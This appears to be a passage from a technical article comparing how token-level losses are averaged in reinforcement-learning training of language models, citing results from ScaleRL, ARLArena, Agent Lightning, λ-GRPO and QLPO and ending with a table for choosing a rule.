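| | Per-response mean: best, last | Token mean: best, last | Balanced Aggregation: best, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8, 34.5 | 36.0, 33.6 | 36.3, 34.2 |
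| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1, 31.7 | 35.4, 32.9 | 34.2, 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5, 44.8 | 48.8, 43.6 | 49.3, 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1, 46.1 | 48.4, 43.5 | 48.8, 46.4 |

The ranking of the token mean and the per-response mean reverses between the two models, though not in every comparison. The token mean scores higher in three of the four comparisons on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but lower in three of the four on Qwen3-1.7B. Most gaps are about a point, and the largest is 2.7. Balanced Aggregation has the highest figure in five of the eight columns of results. It does best on Qwen3-1.7B with DAPO-17k, where it lost 2.3 points after its peak while the other rules lost about 5.

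The paper attributes the flip to two properties of response lengths. Lengths varied more on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so weighting responses equally did more harm on that model. On Qwen3-1.7B, the gap in length between correct and wrong responses was larger, which hurts the token mean by skewing the balance between the two groups. This explanation is plausible, and both quantities are easy to log. But the two models also differ in size, tuning and token limit (2,048 for one and 8,192 for the other), any of which could produce the same flip.

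### Longer training runs

Most of these runs lasted 1,000 steps or fewer, which may favour a rule that learns fast and then stalls. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to separate speed from final performance. They fitted each run's accuracy on held-out problems, $R_C$, as a function of the compute spent, $C$:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

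$R_0$ is the starting accuracy, and $R_{\max}$ is the upper limit it approaches during the run. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which accuracy has made half of its total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply accuracy rises.

Suppose accuracy starts at 20% under two rules, both with $B=2$. The first rule has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway from the starting accuracy to that ceiling after 2,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 64% but needs 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. The first rule leads by 40% to 29% after 2,000 GPU-hours, but the second leads by 61.4% to 59.4% after 16,000.

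Khatri and colleagues compared three rules on an 8-billion-parameter model: the per-response mean, a token mean over the whole batch, and a token mean over each prompt's responses followed by an average over prompts. The third rule had the highest performance ceiling, so they used it in ScaleRL, the training recipe they ran for up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

The ScaleRL paper doesn't present this as a large effect. Three repeats of ScaleRL gave an error margin of 2 points on the ceiling. By comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in the first set of experiments. A second set of runs, of 16,000 GPU-hours each, tested versions of ScaleRL with individual parts put back to their original settings, and most reached similar ceilings. The paper concludes that the averaging rule mainly affects how efficiently a run uses compute.

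These runs may understate how much the averaging rule can matter, because ScaleRL forces the model to stop thinking after about 12,000 tokens and give its answer. This keeps a few extremely long responses from dominating a batch.

### Agents

The differences are larger in agent training, where the evidence also conflicts. In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on four kinds of task. In ALFWorld, the model does household tasks described in text. In WebShop, it makes purchases on a simulated shopping site, and in Sokoban it solves box-pushing puzzles. The fourth kind is mathematics problems, for which the model can use tools. A mathematics problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds. The table gives success rates.

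| | Token mean | Per-response mean |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62.4% | 72.6% |
| WebShop | 57.7% | 51.3% |
| Sokoban | 83.9% | 68.7% |
| AIME | 50.0% | 27.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 30.8% | 21.6% |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that response lengths vary most in the mathematics tasks, where the per-response mean did worst on AIME. The result also fits the pattern in *Part I*, since the mathematics tasks were the only ones on which they started from a base model. The other three tasks started from a tuned model, but they don't fit the pattern, because the per-response mean did best only on ALFWorld. The researchers conclude that the averaging rule has a limited effect, which is hard to reconcile with this table.

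He, Zhang and colleagues, who built Agent Lightning, came to prefer averaging the tokens within each attempt and then averaging over attempts. They found that the token mean could make training unstable in its later stages when a batch contained many long failures. They compared the two rules by training the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to fix bugs in Python projects. With baselines computed over attempts, the token mean reached at most 33.1% on validation tasks, while the per-attempt average reached 38.2% and entropy grew more slowly.

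That 5-point gap is encouraging but not conclusive. With about 400 test tasks, a success rate near 35% has a standard error of 2.4 points, so the difference between two independent rates has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Testing both models on the same tasks probably reduces that somewhat, but picking each run's peak adds error.

The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because they tested different rules. *ARLArena* treats every turn as a separate response, so its per-response mean limits the influence of long turns but gives more weight to sessions with more turns. The rule in Agent Lightning gives every session the same weight, which limits the influence of long failed sessions.

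Masking harmful failed responses may be a more direct remedy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues traced the collapse of CISPO and SAPO, two methods with loose clipping, mainly to failed responses that the updated model had already made much less likely. Masking those responses raised ALFWorld success from 54.4% to 78.9% for CISPO and from 25.2% to 76.9% for SAPO. Nobody has tested whether the same mask would fix the instability in Agent Lightning. If it did, a trainer could keep the token mean.

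### Letting training choose the weights

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, make the preference for long or short responses a trainable parameter, $\lambda$. They start from the token mean and multiply the token weights of response $i$ by

$$f_i=G\,\frac{e^{h_i^{\lambda}}}{\sum_j e^{h_j^{\lambda}}},\qquad h_i=1+\frac{L_i-\bar L}{9\,\sigma_L}$$

where $\bar L$ and $\sigma_L$ are the mean and standard deviation of lengths in the group. At $\lambda=0$, every factor is 1 and the rule is the token mean. A positive $\lambda$ favours long responses and a negative one favours short responses.

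The preference is mild unless $\lambda$ is far from zero. In the running example, setting $\lambda=-1$ changes the shares from 5, 15, 30 and 50% to about 6, 17, 31 and 46%.

The optimiser learns $\lambda$ by adjusting it to increase the training objective, which before the first update is proportional to $\sum_i f_i L_i A_i$. In the example, the products $L_iA_i$ are 50, 150, −300 and −500, so giving the short responses more weight increases the objective, and $\lambda$ falls. If the long responses were the correct ones, $\lambda$ would rise. The adjustment therefore shifts weight towards whichever lengths are currently successful. This raises the objective without improving the model, so the learned value is not guaranteed to be good for training.

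The results are modestly positive. Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 base models for 160 steps and averaged accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks:

| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response mean | 35.9% | 42.8% | 51.8% |
| Token mean | 36.5% | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| λ-GRPO | 37.8% | 43.8% | 53.5% |

The two standard rules, the per-response mean and the token mean, scored within 0.6 points of each other at every model size. λ-GRPO's average score was 1.0 to 1.9 points higher than the per-response mean's, but it didn't lead on every benchmark. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it beat the token mean by 4.7 points on AMC and lost to it by 2 points on MATH500. AMC accounted for more than a third of the gain in the average score.

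### Asking for brevity openly

There are better ways to reduce verbosity than changing the averaging rule, because the rule's effect on length varies widely between experiments and can reverse direction. In the 3-billion-parameter runs by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, responses settled at 680 to 700 tokens under the per-response mean and at 660 to 690 under the other two rules. In other experiments, such as the comparison of GSPO with LUSPO, removing the division by length made responses more than 50% longer.

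A length penalty makes the preference explicit, but it can make training discourage a correct answer. Suppose seven of eight responses are correct, and the penalty is 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens. Six correct responses have 1,000 tokens and get a reward of 0.9. The seventh has 5,000 and gets 0.5, and the wrong one has 1,000 and gets −0.1. The mean reward is 0.725, so the long correct response has an advantage of −0.225, and the update makes it less likely. That is desirable if the extra 4,000 tokens were padding, but harmful if they contained a more reliable method.

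*QLPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this change of sign by selecting responses instead of changing the reward. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and 8 enter the update. QLPO keeps the proportion of correct and wrong responses about the same, and splits each kind into a shorter and a longer half. It then draws more of the correct responses from the shorter half and more of the wrong ones from the longer half. The rest of the update is ordinary GRPO with a token mean, which Chen and colleagues chose because it is verl's default.

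Selecting responses by length changes what the update estimates, as dividing by length does, but it has the opposite effect on the length of wrong responses. Suppose the four responses of the running example are equally common and QLPO keeps three responses from each favoured half for every one from the other half. In the simple model used earlier to predict changes in length, QLPO then shortens correct responses by an average of 0.05 tokens per unit of step size and wrong ones by 0.10. The per-response mean lengthens wrong responses.

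These are the results on AIME 2024, with average length in tokens:

| Model | GRPO | QLPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 40.8%, 9,674 | 40.8%, 6,285 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.1%, 12,237 | 57.9%, 9,223 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.0%, 4,982 | 5.0%, 2,437 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28.3%, 1,880 | 29.1%, 1,446 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.3%, 13,355 | 82.1%, 9,692 |

Across all five models and five benchmarks, the reduction in length ranges from 12 to 68%, with a median of 29%, although Chen and colleagues give the range as 30 to 70%. Accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points on average, so most of the removed text seems to have been unnecessary. The length penalties that Lamparth and colleagues tested reduced TriviaQA accuracy more, but their experiments used a learned reward model, which can reward other superficial traits in place of length more easily than a correctness checker can.

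QLPO has to generate twice as many responses per update as the GRPO runs in this table. Selection also has to account for correctness. Chen and colleagues tested GFPO, which keeps the shortest responses whether or not they are correct, and found that it could make the growth in length worse. A shortest-only filter may keep mostly short wrong answers, and the update then teaches the model to avoid short responses.

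### Current practice and a guide to choosing

Open training work in 2026 uses different averaging rules. *ARLArena* and *QLPO*, among other papers, start from the token mean, which is the default in TRL and verl. Agent Lightning and slime average over attempts, and Tang and colleagues switched to the per-response mean for Ring-Zero.

A token mean over the whole batch is a reasonable default. Its gradient points in the right direction when batches are large, and no comparison on mathematics shows it doing consistently worse than another rule by more than the likely noise. The table lists situations that justify a different rule.

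| Situation | Rule | What it estimates | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special reason to prefer another rule, or a base model learning long reasoning | Token mean over the whole batch | Policy gradient divided by mean length | Long failures late in training; averaging piece by piece |
| Token weights should stay fixed as responses grow | Constant divisor | Policy gradient times a constant | Noise from long responses; a divisor tied to the token limit |
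| Prompts with long answers dominate the batch | Token mean per prompt, then over prompts | Each prompt's gradient divided by its mean length, averaged | Too much weight on prompts with short answers |
| Wrong responses are much longer than correct ones, and the trainer reuses samples | Balanced Aggregation | For 0-or-1 rewards, a positive multiple of each prompt's gradient | Noise when only one or two responses are correct |
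| Long failures destabilise an agent | Mean per attempt, then over attempts | Mean of per-token values | Wrong attempts getting longer; loss of long correct solutions |
| Responses are too long | Keep the rule and add QLPO or a length penalty | Gradient with a deliberate preference for brevity | Accuracy on problems that need long answers |
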